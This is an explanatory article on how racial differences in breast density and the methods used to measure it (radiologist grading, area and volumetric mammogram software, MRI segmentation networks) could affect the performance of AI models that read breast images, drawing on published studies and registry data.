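# Racial differences in breast density and tissue, and their effect on AI that reads breast images

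## Breast tissue, racial categories and distribution shift

Breast density is how much of a breast is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. It matters in cancer screening because dense breasts are harder to examine by X-ray and women who have them develop breast cancer more often. Average density differs between racial groups, and the size of the difference depends on how density is measured. Hospitals and screening programmes have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) models that grade density, mark suspicious areas or estimate a woman's risk, and many of these models were trained on images of women of mainly European ancestry. Researchers have therefore asked whether the models work less well for other women, and whether differences in breast tissue are the reason.

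The question of whether racial differences in breast tissue affect AI involves three claims that each need their own evidence: that groups differ in breast tissue, that images reveal a patient's race, and that models perform unequally across groups. A model could read images equally well for all groups even if their tissue differs. It could also do badly in one group because of old scanners or poor labels, even if tissue has no effect.

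### Breast tissue and density

Fibroglandular tissue (FGT) consists of the glands that produce milk and the fibrous tissue that supports them. Fat fills the space around the glands and gives the breast its shape. A mammogram is a low-dose X-ray image of the breast. FGT absorbs more X-rays than fat does, so fewer reach the detector behind it. As a result, FGT appears white in the image and fat appears dark.

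Tumours, like dense tissue, absorb X-rays strongly. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two have similar brightness on a mammogram, which makes them hard for both radiologists and AI systems to tell apart. A mammogram also flattens a three-dimensional organ into two dimensions, so healthy tissue above or below a tumour can overlap it in the image and hide it, which radiologists call masking. The amount of dense tissue is a good predictor of masking, but *More than density*, a Dutch study of a model for predicting masking, notes that it is not the only one.

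Radiologists usually grade density by eye on the four-level scale of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. Categories C and D count as "dense". The table gives the current wording from ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) and screening results from *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography* (2024), in which Payne, Hickman and colleagues followed 49,948 women aged 50 to 70 at one British site. They graded density with software whose four grades correspond to the BI-RADS categories.

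| Category | ACR wording | Share of women | Sensitivity | All cancers per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The breasts are almost entirely fatty" | 17.3% | 75.0% | 7.4 | 23.9 |
| B | "There are scattered areas of fibroglandular density" | 46.4% | 73.5% | 12.2 | 35.5 |
| C | "The breasts are heterogeneously dense, which may obscure small masses" | 26.6% | 59.8% | 14.2 | 45.9 |
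| D | "The breasts are extremely dense, which lowers the sensitivity of mammography" | 9.7% | 51.3% | 16.1 | 43.9 |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the number of "interval" cancers, which are those found within 40 months of a normal screen. A false positive is an examination or image region flagged as suspicious when no cancer or abnormality is present. Payne and colleagues counted a false positive when a woman was called back for more tests and then had no cancer diagnosis before her next screen.

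Masking explains only part of the drop in sensitivity from 75.0% to 51.3%. Half of the interval cancers appeared more than two years after the screen, and some of those tumours may have been absent or too small to see at the time. Shorter follow-up gives higher sensitivity, but a similar drop as density increases. The review *Dense breasts and women's health* cites 111,898 Dutch mammograms with 24 months of follow-up, where sensitivity fell from 85.7% in the least dense group to 61.0% in the densest.

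Besides hiding tumors, density is itself a risk factor for breast cancer. *Understanding Susceptibility to Breast Cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which the relative risk rose from 1.79 for breasts that were 5–24% dense to 4.64 for those above 75%. The cancer rates in the British table only about double from category A to D, but they are unadjusted, and the women in category D were on average nearly four years younger than those in category A, which lowers their rate.

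A BI-RADS category is a verbal judgement and does not translate neatly into a percentage. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the 2025 edition directs attention to the densest region of the breast more than to the overall share of FGT. Studies that want a number use one of two others:

Percent density = 100 × dense area ÷ total breast area (or 100 × dense volume ÷ total breast volume)

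Absolute density = dense area in cm² (or dense volume in cm³)

The difference between absolute and percent density matters a great deal when comparing groups. If two women each have 60 cm³ of dense tissue, one in a breast of 400 cm³ and the other in a breast of 1,000 cm³, their absolute density is the same. Both have the same amount of tissue in which a tumour could arise, but the second woman has more fat around it, so her percent density is 6% and the first woman's is 15%. The software in the British study, which puts the boundary between B and C at 7.5% by volume, would classify the smaller breast as dense and the larger one as not dense.

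Women with a higher body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) tend to have more fat in the breast and therefore lower percent density. In *International breast density and cancer risk assessment workshop*, Shepherd, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue that this effect distorts both BI-RADS grades and some commercial percent measures. They expect that where women with dense breasts are offered extra screening, some Black women will be offered too little and some Asian women more than necessary. They suggest absolute dense volume as one remedy, because it varies less with BMI and race.

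### Race as a recorded category

Race in these studies means the category in a patient's record, often one she chose. Moore, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Determinants of Mammographic Breast Density by Race Among a Large Screening Population*, used self-reported race from women screened in St. Louis and excluded 2,156 women for whom it was missing. Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation Into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, took race from the demographic data in a public breast MRI dataset. Neither study measured genetic ancestry. The categories are social and differ between countries, and women of varied descent share the same label.

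Racial categories also correlate with other factors that affect the breast. In St. Louis, the African American women had a mean BMI of 32.4, against 28.3 for the non-Hispanic White women. More of them had given birth before the age of 25, and about half as many had used menopausal hormones. Each of these is a potential confounder, a third factor related to both race and the outcome that can create or hide an apparent link between them.

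In the same study, adjusting for confounders reversed the direction of the racial difference in density. Extremely dense breasts were less common among the African American women, and the raw counts imply an odds ratio of about 0.35 relative to White women (comparing extremely dense with almost entirely fatty breasts). After Moore and colleagues adjusted for BMI, age, childbearing and other factors, the odds ratio was 1.31. BMI alone accounted for 26.2% of the variation in density, and the full set of factors, including race, accounted for about 33%, leaving most of it unexplained. The adjusted odds ratio does not identify the cause of the remaining racial difference, which could be biology or something about the women's lives that the clinic did not record.

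Zafari and colleagues simplify when they draw a causal diagram with an arrow from ethnicity to breast density. The arrow stands for several causes, some of which, like body weight, vary widely within every group.

AI researchers are more guarded about causes. Huti and colleagues found that their models performed differently for Black and White patients, but also that the two groups differed in age, hormone-receptor status and chemotherapy before surgery. They wrote that the cause of the bias "remains to be established". *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason for caution. A gap between groups may come from a real biological difference or from unequal access to care, and both can produce exactly the same pattern in the data. In the paper's example, patients had unequal chances of being referred to a skin clinic, so race predicts disease in the clinic's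 records without any biological link. Researchers need outside knowledge to tell which explanation is correct, because observational data alone cannot settle it.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, or between groups within either. Let X be the image and Y the label the model should predict, such as cancer or no cancer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each kind of image occurs with each label, and shift means that it differs between the datasets or groups. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Three of these types are directly relevant to breast tissue.

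The mix of images, P(X), can change. Zafari and colleagues compared three public mammogram collections, from the United States, China and Vietnam, and found large differences in how often each density category occurred. If a model trained on one collection were used on another, the mix of images would differ from its training data. The collections also differ in equipment and in how patients came to be included, so the differences in density can't be attributed to population alone. Abdelsamea and colleagues call it covariate shift when only P(X) changes and the relation between image and label, P(Y given X), stays the same.

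The frequency of disease, P(Y), can change while each disease looks the same. In the data used by Huti and colleagues, the label was the type of tumour. Luminal A, a subtype that usually has oestrogen receptors, was found in 442 of 651 White patients (68%) and 107 of 203 Black patients (53%). A model trained to match the rate in White patients would start with too high a probability of Luminal A for Black patients.

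Finally, the same disease can look different in different groups, which changes P(X given Y). Jones and colleagues give the example that breast cancer presents differently in men and women because the density of their breast tissue differs. The same reasoning would apply to two groups of women with different average density. A one-centimetre tumour that stands out when surrounded by fat may not stand out when surrounded by FGT.

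On paper these are separate, but in a real dataset they mix, because

P(X) = P(X given cancer) × P(cancer) + P(X given no cancer) × P(no cancer).

A change in any term on the right of the equation will usually change the mix of images on the left. Density makes the types of shift overlap more than usual, because denser breasts both look different in images and have a higher frequency of cancer. Telling the types apart still matters in practice. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that adjusting a model's output scores can correct for a new disease frequency, but only if nothing else has shifted.

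### Four routes from tissue to unequal performance

A flexible model trained on plenty of examples of every kind of breast could perform well on a new mix, so distribution shift does not by itself produce errors. A difference in tissue could lead to a difference in performance in four main ways, which call for different remedies.

One problem is a shortage of training examples. Huti and colleagues describe bias as commonly arising when the data differ between groups and one group is scarce in the training set. If extremely dense breasts are rare in the training data, the model has little chance to learn what a tumour looks like in them. MIAS, an older British collection of mammograms, contains no patients with extremely dense breasts, according to Zafari and colleagues, so a model trained only on it would have no examples to learn from. A standard correction gives each training image a weight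 equal to its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the training data. This helps when a tissue type is uncommon, but when it is missing, the denominator is zero and there are no images to reweight, so the remedy is to collect more. Castro and colleagues note that in this case there is no guarantee of how the model will behave.

More images will not help much if the tissue is harder to read. In the pooled British figures, screening found 74% of the cancers in breasts of density category A or B and 57% of those in C or D. If two groups of women were read with this same skill, and 30% of cancers occurred in dense breasts in one group and 60% in the other, overall sensitivity would be 69% and 64%. That five-point gap would appear even though women with the same density were read equally well in both groups. It is fairly small, given that the share of cancers in dense breasts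 is twice as high in the second group. Jones and colleagues argue that when disease presents differently across groups, fairness testing should not assume that it is equally predictable in all of them, and that a performance gap alone is a poor measure of bias in the algorithm. The missed cancers still harm the women, and another kind of scan may help them.

A model may also use tissue as a proxy for group membership. Researchers test how well images predict group membership by training a classifier and reporting its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, did this for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, though none of the datasets contained breast images. The AUC ranged from 0.642, for sex from photographs of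 the retina, to 0.986, for sex from chest X-rays. For race from chest X-rays, it was 0.936 and 0.951.

They explain why this matters with an identity from probability theory. For an image x, a label y and groups a,

p(y given x) = Σₐ p(y given x, a) × p(a given x).

The last term is the probability of each group given the image. If it is close to 1 for one group, the model can in effect apply a separate rule to that group. If the image reveals nothing about group, the term equals each group's share of the population, and the model applies the same blend of rules to everyone. A separate rule does harm when it encodes something accidental, for example that women of one group had cancer more often at the training hospital because only the sickest were referred there. Density predicts cancer as well as, to some degree, group, so removing it from a model to hide race would also discard a legitimate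 risk factor.

The remaining way racial differences can affect a model is through labels and thresholds set on another group. To test the effect of faulty labels, Jones and Glocker marked 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy in the training data. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9, since the model could apply the correct rule it learned from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further.

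Even when every label is correct, a recall threshold can fail if cancer is more or less common than it was in the training data. Suppose a model detects a feature that is twenty times as common in women with cancer as in women without. In category A of the British study, where 7.4 women per 1,000 have cancer, a woman with this feature has a 13% chance of cancer. In category D, where the rate is 16.1 per 1,000, her chance is 25%. A model that learned the lower rate would still report 13% for women whose real chance is 25%, so a rule to recall everyone above 20% would miss them. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) explains that decision rules tuned at one disease frequency may not hold at another, and recommends recalibrating the model. Payne and colleagues found a similar problem with age. The percent density that best identified women who would have an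 interval cancer was 8.15% for women up to 60 and 5.15% for older women. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true cut-offs may be closer than that, but a single cut-off for everyone could suit neither group.

A measured difference in tissue makes each of these routes possible but doesn't prove that any of them occurs. To show that tissue contributes to a gap in AI performance, a study has to compare women from different groups who have similar density and see whether the gap shrinks. Shepherd and colleagues report one such result, which the radiologist Fredrik Strand presented at the 2025 workshop. All the women had breast cancer, and on mammograms from up to four years before diagnosis, AI detection models gave Asian women lower scores than Swedish women. Adjusting for density, the most obvious explanation, did not remove the difference. The women came from different regions, so scanners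 and screening practice may also have differed.

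## Measuring the same breast by X-ray and by MRI

Adjusting for density, as in the comparison of Asian and Swedish women, removes the effect of density only if the density measurements are accurate. A method that reads too high or too low in one group can show a difference where the tissue is the same, or hide a real one. Researchers can't weigh the FGT in a living breast, so they check methods against each other. They often use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as the standard because it images the breast in three dimensions, which separates tissues that overlap on a mammogram.

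### Ninety-nine women, four measurements

In *Agreement of Mammographic Measures of Volumetric Breast Density to MRI*, Wang, Azziz and colleagues (2013) measured breast density in 99 women at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), using three automated mammogram methods and one MRI method. Each woman had a screening mammogram and a screening MRI within a year of each other, normal or benign findings, and no history of breast cancer or breast surgery. The team compared one mammogram of the left breast, taken from above, with the MRI of that breast. The mammogram methods were single-energy X-ray absorptiometry (SXA), which came from UCSF, and two commercial programs, Quantra and Volpara.

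The table gives the median for each method. The last column shows the average difference each method would measure between two women whose percent density differs by 10 points on MRI. It comes from the straight line that Wang and colleagues fitted between each method and MRI.

| Method | Percent FGT volume | FGT volume (cm³) | Breast volume (cm³) | Difference per 10 points on MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
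| MRI | 24.0% | 102.3 | 460.4 | 10 |
| SXA | 36.7% | 192.6 | 514.0 | 9.1 |
| Quantra | 22.0% | 101.0 | 441.0 | 3.3 |
| Volpara | 13.3% | 64.8 | 558.3 | 3.5 |

The methods agreed best on total breast volume, with an R² of 0.91 for all three programs. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For FGT volume, which the team compared on a logarithmic scale, R² was as low as 0.40. Percent density was in between, and SXA came closest to MRI with an R² of 0.78. Gubern-Mérida, Kallenberg and colleagues (2014) found the same order in *Volumetric Breast Density Estimation from Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, which compared a commercial program with MRI on 186 examinations. Their correlations were 0.97 for breast volume, 0.93 for percent density and 0.85 for FGT volume.

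Wang and colleagues also sorted the women into quarters by each method and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa with MRI was between 0.63 and 0.72 for percent density. For FGT volume, it ranged from 0.47 with Quantra to 0.64 with Volpara. Quantra's median FGT volume was almost identical to MRI's, yet its sorting of the women agreed least with MRI's, so a matching average is poor evidence that a method measures individuals correctly.

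For comparisons between racial groups, the last column of the table matters most. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 9 points with SXA and a little over 3 with Quantra or Volpara. Two studies of the same two groups could therefore report very different gaps because they used different software. Expressing the gap in standard deviations of each method's readings avoids most of this problem.

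The team attributed most of the disagreement to total breast volume. On MRI, the boundary between the breast and the fat of the chest wall is hard to locate, and on a mammogram the measured volume depends on how much of the breast the technologist pulls onto the detector. Two mammograms of one woman on the same day gave substantially different breast volumes. But errors in FGT probably affect percent density at least as much. The typical error of SXA against MRI was 108 cm³ for breast volume, about a fifth of SXA's median breast volume, and 65 cm³ for FGT, about a third of its median FGT volume.

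The women were also unusual in that their mean BMI was 23.1, well below that of either racial group in the St. Louis study, and 78 of the 99 had a close relative with breast cancer. The paper's table of patient characteristics does not include race. The results are therefore good evidence that the methods differ, but they provide little evidence about whether the methods work equally well in larger breasts or in different racial groups.

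### Grading by eye

Most women still learn their density from a radiologist's visual grading, which the UCSF comparison did not include. The radiologist picks a BI-RADS category without measuring anything, so the result depends on who reads the mammogram. The review *Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* reports that among 83 radiologists, the share of women graded as dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%, with a median of 38.7%. When women had a second mammogram, their label switched between dense and non-dense in 10% of cases if the same radiologist read both, and in 17.2% if a different radiologist read the second.

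Some of that range reflects different patients, but radiologists who grade the same images still differ considerably, though by less. In *Breast Density Evaluation According to BI-RADS 5th Edition on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, three radiologists graded breast density in 1,075 women and classified 38.8%, 41.9% and 45.6% of them as dense, while Quantra classified 49% as dense. In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, by Van der Waal, den Heeten and colleagues (2015), three readers graded 992 Dutch examinations, and the share they placed in the densest category ranged from 5.5% to 17.9%.

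Differences between radiologists can look like racial differences when the groups attend different hospitals. If the first of the three radiologists in the tomosynthesis study worked at a hospital with mostly Black patients and the third at one with mostly White patients, a gap of nearly 7 percentage points would appear even if the two groups had identical breasts. A study can reduce this error by comparing only women whose images were graded by the same radiologist.

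### Counting dense pixels

Area methods replace the radiologist's overall impression with a count of white pixels. The older tool Cumulus is semi-automated: a trained reader sets a brightness threshold on each image, and the program counts everything above it as dense. The Laboratory for Individualized Breast Radiodensity Assessment (LIBRA), a free program from the University of Pennsylvania, does the whole task automatically. Keller, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preliminary evaluation of the publicly available Laboratory for Breast Radiodensity Assessment (LIBRA)*, describe its steps:

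1. An edge-detection algorithm finds the outline of the breast and cuts away the chest muscle.
2. A clustering algorithm called fuzzy c-means sorts the remaining pixels into groups with similar grey levels.
3. A trained classifier decides which of these groups are dense tissue.
4. The program adds up the dense pixels to get the dense area and, from that, percent density.

Percent area on a mammogram does not account for depth. A layer of FGT one centimetre thick adds the same area as one four centimetres thick if both look white. Percent area also leaves out fat above and below the dense tissue, so it is usually higher than percent volume. Among the 318 women without cancer in the study by Keller and colleagues, mean percent density was 27.1% by area with LIBRA and 11.6% by volume with Quantra. The British study *Assessing the usefulness of a novel MRI-based breast density estimation algorithm*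 found a smaller gap in women aged 31 to 49 at high genetic risk, whose percent volume on MRI was 8.1 points lower than their percent area with Cumulus.

Area and volume also relate differently to body weight. In the full sample of 424 women, 106 of whom had cancer, Keller and colleagues found that the correlation with BMI was 0.10 for dense area, 0.42 for dense volume, and −0.31 for one of the two percent measures. Dense volume had the strongest correlation of the four measures, which complicates the proposal by Shepherd and colleagues to use absolute dense volume because it varies less with BMI. The choice of sample may have exaggerated that correlation, since the women with cancer had both higher BMI and more dense tissue. Even so, a group with a higher average BMI than another could have both a lower percent density and a higher dense volume, and both measurements could be correct.

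Image processing is another source of error for area methods. A digital detector produces a raw image, in which brightness depends directly on how many X-rays arrived. The manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast to make a processed image for the radiologist. LIBRA accepts either kind, and many hospitals keep only the processed one. Habel, Alexeeff and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of fully automated mammographic density measures using LIBRA*, tested LIBRA on processed images from 21,150 women in California. Its correlation with Cumulus on Hologic machines was 0.80 for percent density and 0.69 for dense area, and results on General Electric (GE) machines were very similar.

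The link between density and later cancer differed somewhat more between manufacturers. In images taken at an angle from the side, each standard deviation increase in percent density was associated with a 52% higher rate of breast cancer on Hologic machines and a 31% higher rate on GE machines. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference may be small or absent. All the women were non-Hispanic White, so the results can't be compared by race.

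Which images are excluded may matter as much as the measurements. Habel and colleagues dropped 1,110 women whose LIBRA values failed quality checks, having already excluded women whose breasts were too large to fit on one exposure. Excluding women this way does little harm in a single-group study, but in a racial comparison it would remove more women from the group with the higher average BMI, and those women would tend to have low percent density. The two groups would then look more alike than they are.

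### Inferring thickness from X-ray attenuation

Volumetric methods recover the missing depth from physics. X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through tissue, and they weaken faster in FGT than in fat. Suppose the compressed breast is T centimetres thick and the beam at one pixel crosses t centimetres of FGT, with fat making up the rest. If I₀ is the signal without a breast in the way, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the attenuation coefficients of FGT and fat, the detector receives

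I = I₀ × e^(−μ₁t − μ₂(T − t)).

At a pixel with only fat it receives F = I₀ × e^(−μ₂T). Dividing F by I removes both I₀ and T, and taking the logarithm gives the thickness of the FGT:

t = ln(F ÷ I) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₂).

With round values of 0.8 per centimetre for FGT and 0.5 for fat, a pixel that receives half as many X-rays as the fatty one has about 2.3 cm of FGT above it. Multiplying each thickness by the area of a pixel and adding the results gives the volume of FGT. For simplicity, the equation assumes a beam with a single energy and no scattered X-rays.

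Volpara follows this scheme. *Hormone and receptor activator of NF-κB (RANK) pathway gene expression in plasma*, a study that used the program, explains that it finds a reference pixel, treats it as pure fat and compares every other pixel with it. According to *Long-term exposure to insulin and volumetric mammographic density*, Volpara calculates the volume of the whole breast by multiplying the breast's area by the thickness that the machine recorded, with a correction for the rounded edge. Quantra also calculates dense thickness pixel by pixel. Keller and colleagues list the inputs it uses to model the exposure, including the X-ray spectrum, tube voltage and dose. Both programs need raw images, because contrast adjustment breaks the relation between brightness and attenuation.

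An error in recorded thickness changes percent density but, in the equation above, not FGT volume, because T has dropped out. A breast with an area of 100 cm², a true thickness of 5 cm and 60 cm³ of FGT has a percent density of 12%. If the machine records 5.5 cm, the calculated breast volume rises from 500 to 550 cm³ and percent density falls to 10.9%. The plate that compresses the breast can also tilt, making one side thicker than the other. Wang and colleagues cite research in which correcting for tilt improved agreement with MRI. Larger breasts are usually thicker under compression, so thickness errors at the upper end of a machine's range would affect some groups more than others.

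The fatty reference is less reliable in very dense breasts, which may have no pixel with only fat above it. If the reference pixel contains 0.5 cm of FGT, the program underestimates the thickness at every other pixel by 0.5 cm. It would then understate how much the densest women differ from everyone else, and how much any group in which extremely dense breasts are common differs from other groups. This may contribute to the small differences that Quantra and Volpara showed per 10 points on MRI, although the UCSF study did not test it.

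SXA avoids the problem by including a reference block in every image. The technologist attaches the block to the compression plate, and its materials absorb X-rays like fat and like FGT. The software then places each pixel on a scale from fat to FGT. *High mammographic density in women of Ashkenazi Jewish descent* describes this step for an earlier version that used film. *Relationships between mammographic density, tissue microvessel density, and breast biopsy diagnosis* reports that the method was accurate to within 2% on test blocks. In the UCSF women, however, its median percent density was nearly 13 points higher than MRI's.

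SXA and MRI differ mainly because SXA counts the water in body fat, about 15% of the fat's volume, as FGT. When Wang and colleagues subtracted this water, the R² between SXA and MRI percent density rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and most of the bias disappeared.

This extra water could make a group with larger breasts appear to have much more dense tissue when the extra volume is water in fat. The two women described earlier each have 60 cm³ of dense tissue, in breasts of 400 and 1,000 cm³. The smaller breast contains 340 cm³ of fatty tissue and the larger one 940 cm³, so SXA without the correction would add about 51 cm³ of water to the first reading and 141 cm³ to the second, giving totals of about 111 and 201 cm³.

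Even the same program can give different density readings on different machines. *Age and Ethnic Differences in Volumetric Breast Density in New Zealand Women* reports that GE and Siemens machines gave slightly different Volpara densities for the same women, so the researchers corrected the Siemens figures before comparing ethnic groups. Without such a correction, differences between clinics' machines can be mistaken for differences in tissue between groups.

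### Outlining tissue on MRI

For an MRI scan, the woman lies face down with her breasts hanging freely and uncompressed. The scanner produces a stack of slices made up of small blocks called voxels. Many hospitals use settings that suppress the signal from fat, which leaves FGT bright against a dark background. Wang and colleagues separated FGT from fat with fuzzy c-means, the same type of clustering that LIBRA applies to mammograms, and a reader checked every slice. Blood vessels, skin and patches of fat that were not suppressed are also bright, so clustering by brightness alone can count them as FGT.

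Recent programs use neural networks, which learn from scans that people have outlined by hand. Lew, Harouni and colleagues (2024), in *A publicly available deep learning model and dataset for segmentation of breast*, trained two networks that work in sequence. The first marks which voxels in the whole scan belong to the breast. The second takes the scan and that outline, works through the scan in overlapping cubes, and labels each voxel as FGT, blood vessel or neither. The voxel counts then give percent density. Vessels made up 5.7% of the combined volume of FGT and vessels in the hand-drawn outlines, so a program that counts vessels as FGT overestimates FGT by about that much.

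The second network depends on the first, so an error in the breast outline carries over. If the outline includes chest muscle, the second network may label some of it as FGT. Lew and colleagues also trained their networks only on scans with fat suppression. Samperna, Moriakov and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Dixon Method for a Robust Breast and Fibro-Glandular Tissue Segmentation*, warn that training on only one kind of scan, whether with or without fat suppression, limits how well a network generalises.

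### How accurate the networks are, and for whom

Most validation studies report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. Lew and colleagues tested their networks on 15 patients and obtained 0.92 for the breast and 0.86 for fibroglandular tissue (FGT). Percent density differed from the hand-drawn value by 1.1 percentage points on average. Three radiologists who graded the same 15 scans by eye agreed with each other less well, with kappas of 0.38, 0.43 and 0.65.

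Accuracy tends to fall on scans from elsewhere. Müller-Franzes, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023), in *Fibroglandular Tissue Segmentation in Breast MRI Using Vision Transformers*, trained a network in Aachen on scans without fat suppression. Its Dice coefficient for FGT was 0.916 on scans from Aachen and 0.864 on 40 fat-suppressed scans from Duke University, even though the team outlined the breast by hand. The score for an older type of network fell further, from 0.909 to 0.824. Nowakowska, Borkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable attention U-Net for segmentation of fibroglandular tissue and background parenchymal enhancement*, trained a network on scans from a single scanner in Zurich. Its Dice coefficient was 0.82 on 11 scans from three scanners. For most women, the network's estimate of percent density was between 7.3 points below and 6.5 points above the value from hand-drawn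 outlines. The team had excluded scans with poor fat suppression, so errors in routine use are probably larger.

In the largest outside test of the Lew networks, *Validation of Fully-Automated Deep Learning-Based Fibroglandular Tissue Segmentation*, Kuo, Kazerouni and colleagues (2025) in Seattle ran the networks on scans of 100 women at high risk and compared the results with those of two people using a semi-automated clustering method. The two people agreed closely, with a median Dice of 0.94, but the networks reached only 0.82 against either of them. Concordance of FGT volume, which is 1 when two methods give identical values, was 0.60 and 0.63. A radiologist who did not know which method had produced each outline preferred the networks' version in 93 of the 100 cases, so the clustering method, which included vessels and unsuppressed fat, probably caused much of the disagreement. The networks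 sometimes included chest muscle, and both methods had trouble with implants and extremely dense breasts. Only two of the women had almost entirely fatty breasts, so the study provides little evidence about how the networks perform on such breasts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breast density in MRI*, developed a related program with a Dice of 0.88 for FGT and applied it to 1,999 patients in three collections. Its percent density correlated at 0.75 with the radiologists' mammogram grades in the 392 women who had both. Average density was between 10.4% and 11.4% in every collection, which the team takes as a sign of reliability. The similar averages are weak evidence that the program is equally accurate across races, because African American women made up only 12.5% to 22.6% of each collection. If the program read their density 2 points too low, the differences between the collections'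 averages would change by only 0.2 points.

None of these five studies reports accuracy by race. Lew and colleagues trained, tuned and tested their networks on 100 patients, including 74 White, 19 African American and 2 Asian women. A random 15 of these patients would include about three African American women. Four of the five teams tested or applied their programs on the same Duke collection of 922 women with breast cancer, and *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs, and Prostate cancer collections* describes another FGT program trained on it. Mahmoud, Edmonds and colleagues (2025), in *Racial differences in quantitative background parenchymal enhancement on breast magnetic resonance imaging*, have already used the Lew networks, without retraining them, to compare Black and White women in Philadelphia.

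Comparing Dice coefficients between groups would not show whether a network segments FGT equally well in each group, because Dice depends on density. Suppose a network misses 10 cm³ of FGT and wrongly adds 10 cm³ elsewhere. Its Dice is 0.95 in a breast with 200 cm³ of FGT, but 0.80 in a breast with 50 cm³. Müller-Franzes and colleagues found that Dice was lower in less dense breasts, while the average distance between the network's outline and the hand-drawn one did not change with density. A group with less FGT could therefore have a lower Dice even if the network outlines FGT equally well in every group.

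A better test would compare the average error in percent density between groups. The range of errors in Zurich implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A study would need roughly 195 women from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Lew and colleagues needed about eight hours to outline one scan by hand, so the reference outlines for two groups would take more than 3,000 hours.

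## Radiologists' density grades in 866,033 American women

Outlining FGT by hand takes hours per woman, but American radiologists grade density at every screening mammogram, so the largest racial comparisons use these BI-RADS grades, even though radiologists often disagree on them. Kerlikowske, Bissell and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of BMI on Prevalence of Dense Breasts by Race and Ethnicity*, took their grades from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a group of seven US registries that collect mammography records from ordinary clinics.

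The study covers 2,667,207 screening examinations of 866,033 women aged 40 to 74, at 140 facilities, between January 2005 and April 2021. The women reported their own race and ethnicity, and the team left out those who chose another race or more than one. To count each woman once, the team weighted each examination by one divided by her number of examinations.

The table sets the BCSC figures beside those of the 37,839 St. Louis women whom Moore and colleagues studied.

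| Group | Women | A | B | C | D | Dense (C or D) | Obese (BMI of 30 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCSC, Asian | 111,209 | 4.2% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 16.1% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| BCSC, White | 587,320 | 11.3% | 43.2% | 37.6% | 7.9% | 45.5% | 30.6% |
| BCSC, Hispanic | 65,117 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 5.9% | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| BCSC, Black | 102,388 | 12.4% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 58.4% |
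| St. Louis, White | 23,166 | 10.3% | 52.7% | 31.9% | 5.0% | 36.9% | 33.0% |
| St. Louis, African American | 14,673 | 17.3% | 57.8% | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.9% | 56.9% |

In the BCSC, dense breasts were consistently less common in groups with more obesity. The largest differences were in category D, which was more than four times as common among Asian women as among Black women. Almost entirely fatty breasts were about equally common among Black, White and Hispanic women.

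Where a woman had her mammogram seems to affect her density grade about as much as her race does. Radiologists in St. Louis graded 36.9% of White women as dense, almost exactly the same share as among Black women in the BCSC. The St. Louis sample included women over 74, whose breasts tend to be less dense, but the radiologists' grading habits may also have contributed.

Each racial label also covers a wide variety of women. Kerlikowske and colleagues cite a study by Barnard and colleagues (2022) in which extremely dense breasts were most common among Chinese women and least common among American Indian and Alaska Native women. The BCSC figure for Asian women averages Chinese women together with all other Asian subgroups.

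### How the adjustment works

To find out how much of the difference BMI accounts for, Kerlikowske and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that a woman has dense breasts:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + race term + age terms + menopause term + BMI terms.

Age and BMI each have a linear and a squared term, so their effects can follow a curve. The team then calculated predictive margins. For each racial group, the model predicts the probability of dense breasts for every woman in the cohort as if she belonged to that group but kept her own age, menopausal status and BMI. The average of these predictions is the share of the group that would have dense breasts if its members had the same mix of ages, menopausal statuses and BMIs as the whole cohort. The prevalence ratio is this share divided by the overall prevalence, which weights each group by its share of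 the population in the 2020 US census. A ratio of 1.08 means dense breasts are 8% more common in the group than overall.

| Group | Unadjusted | Adjusted for age and menopause | Adjusted for age, menopause and BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| White | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

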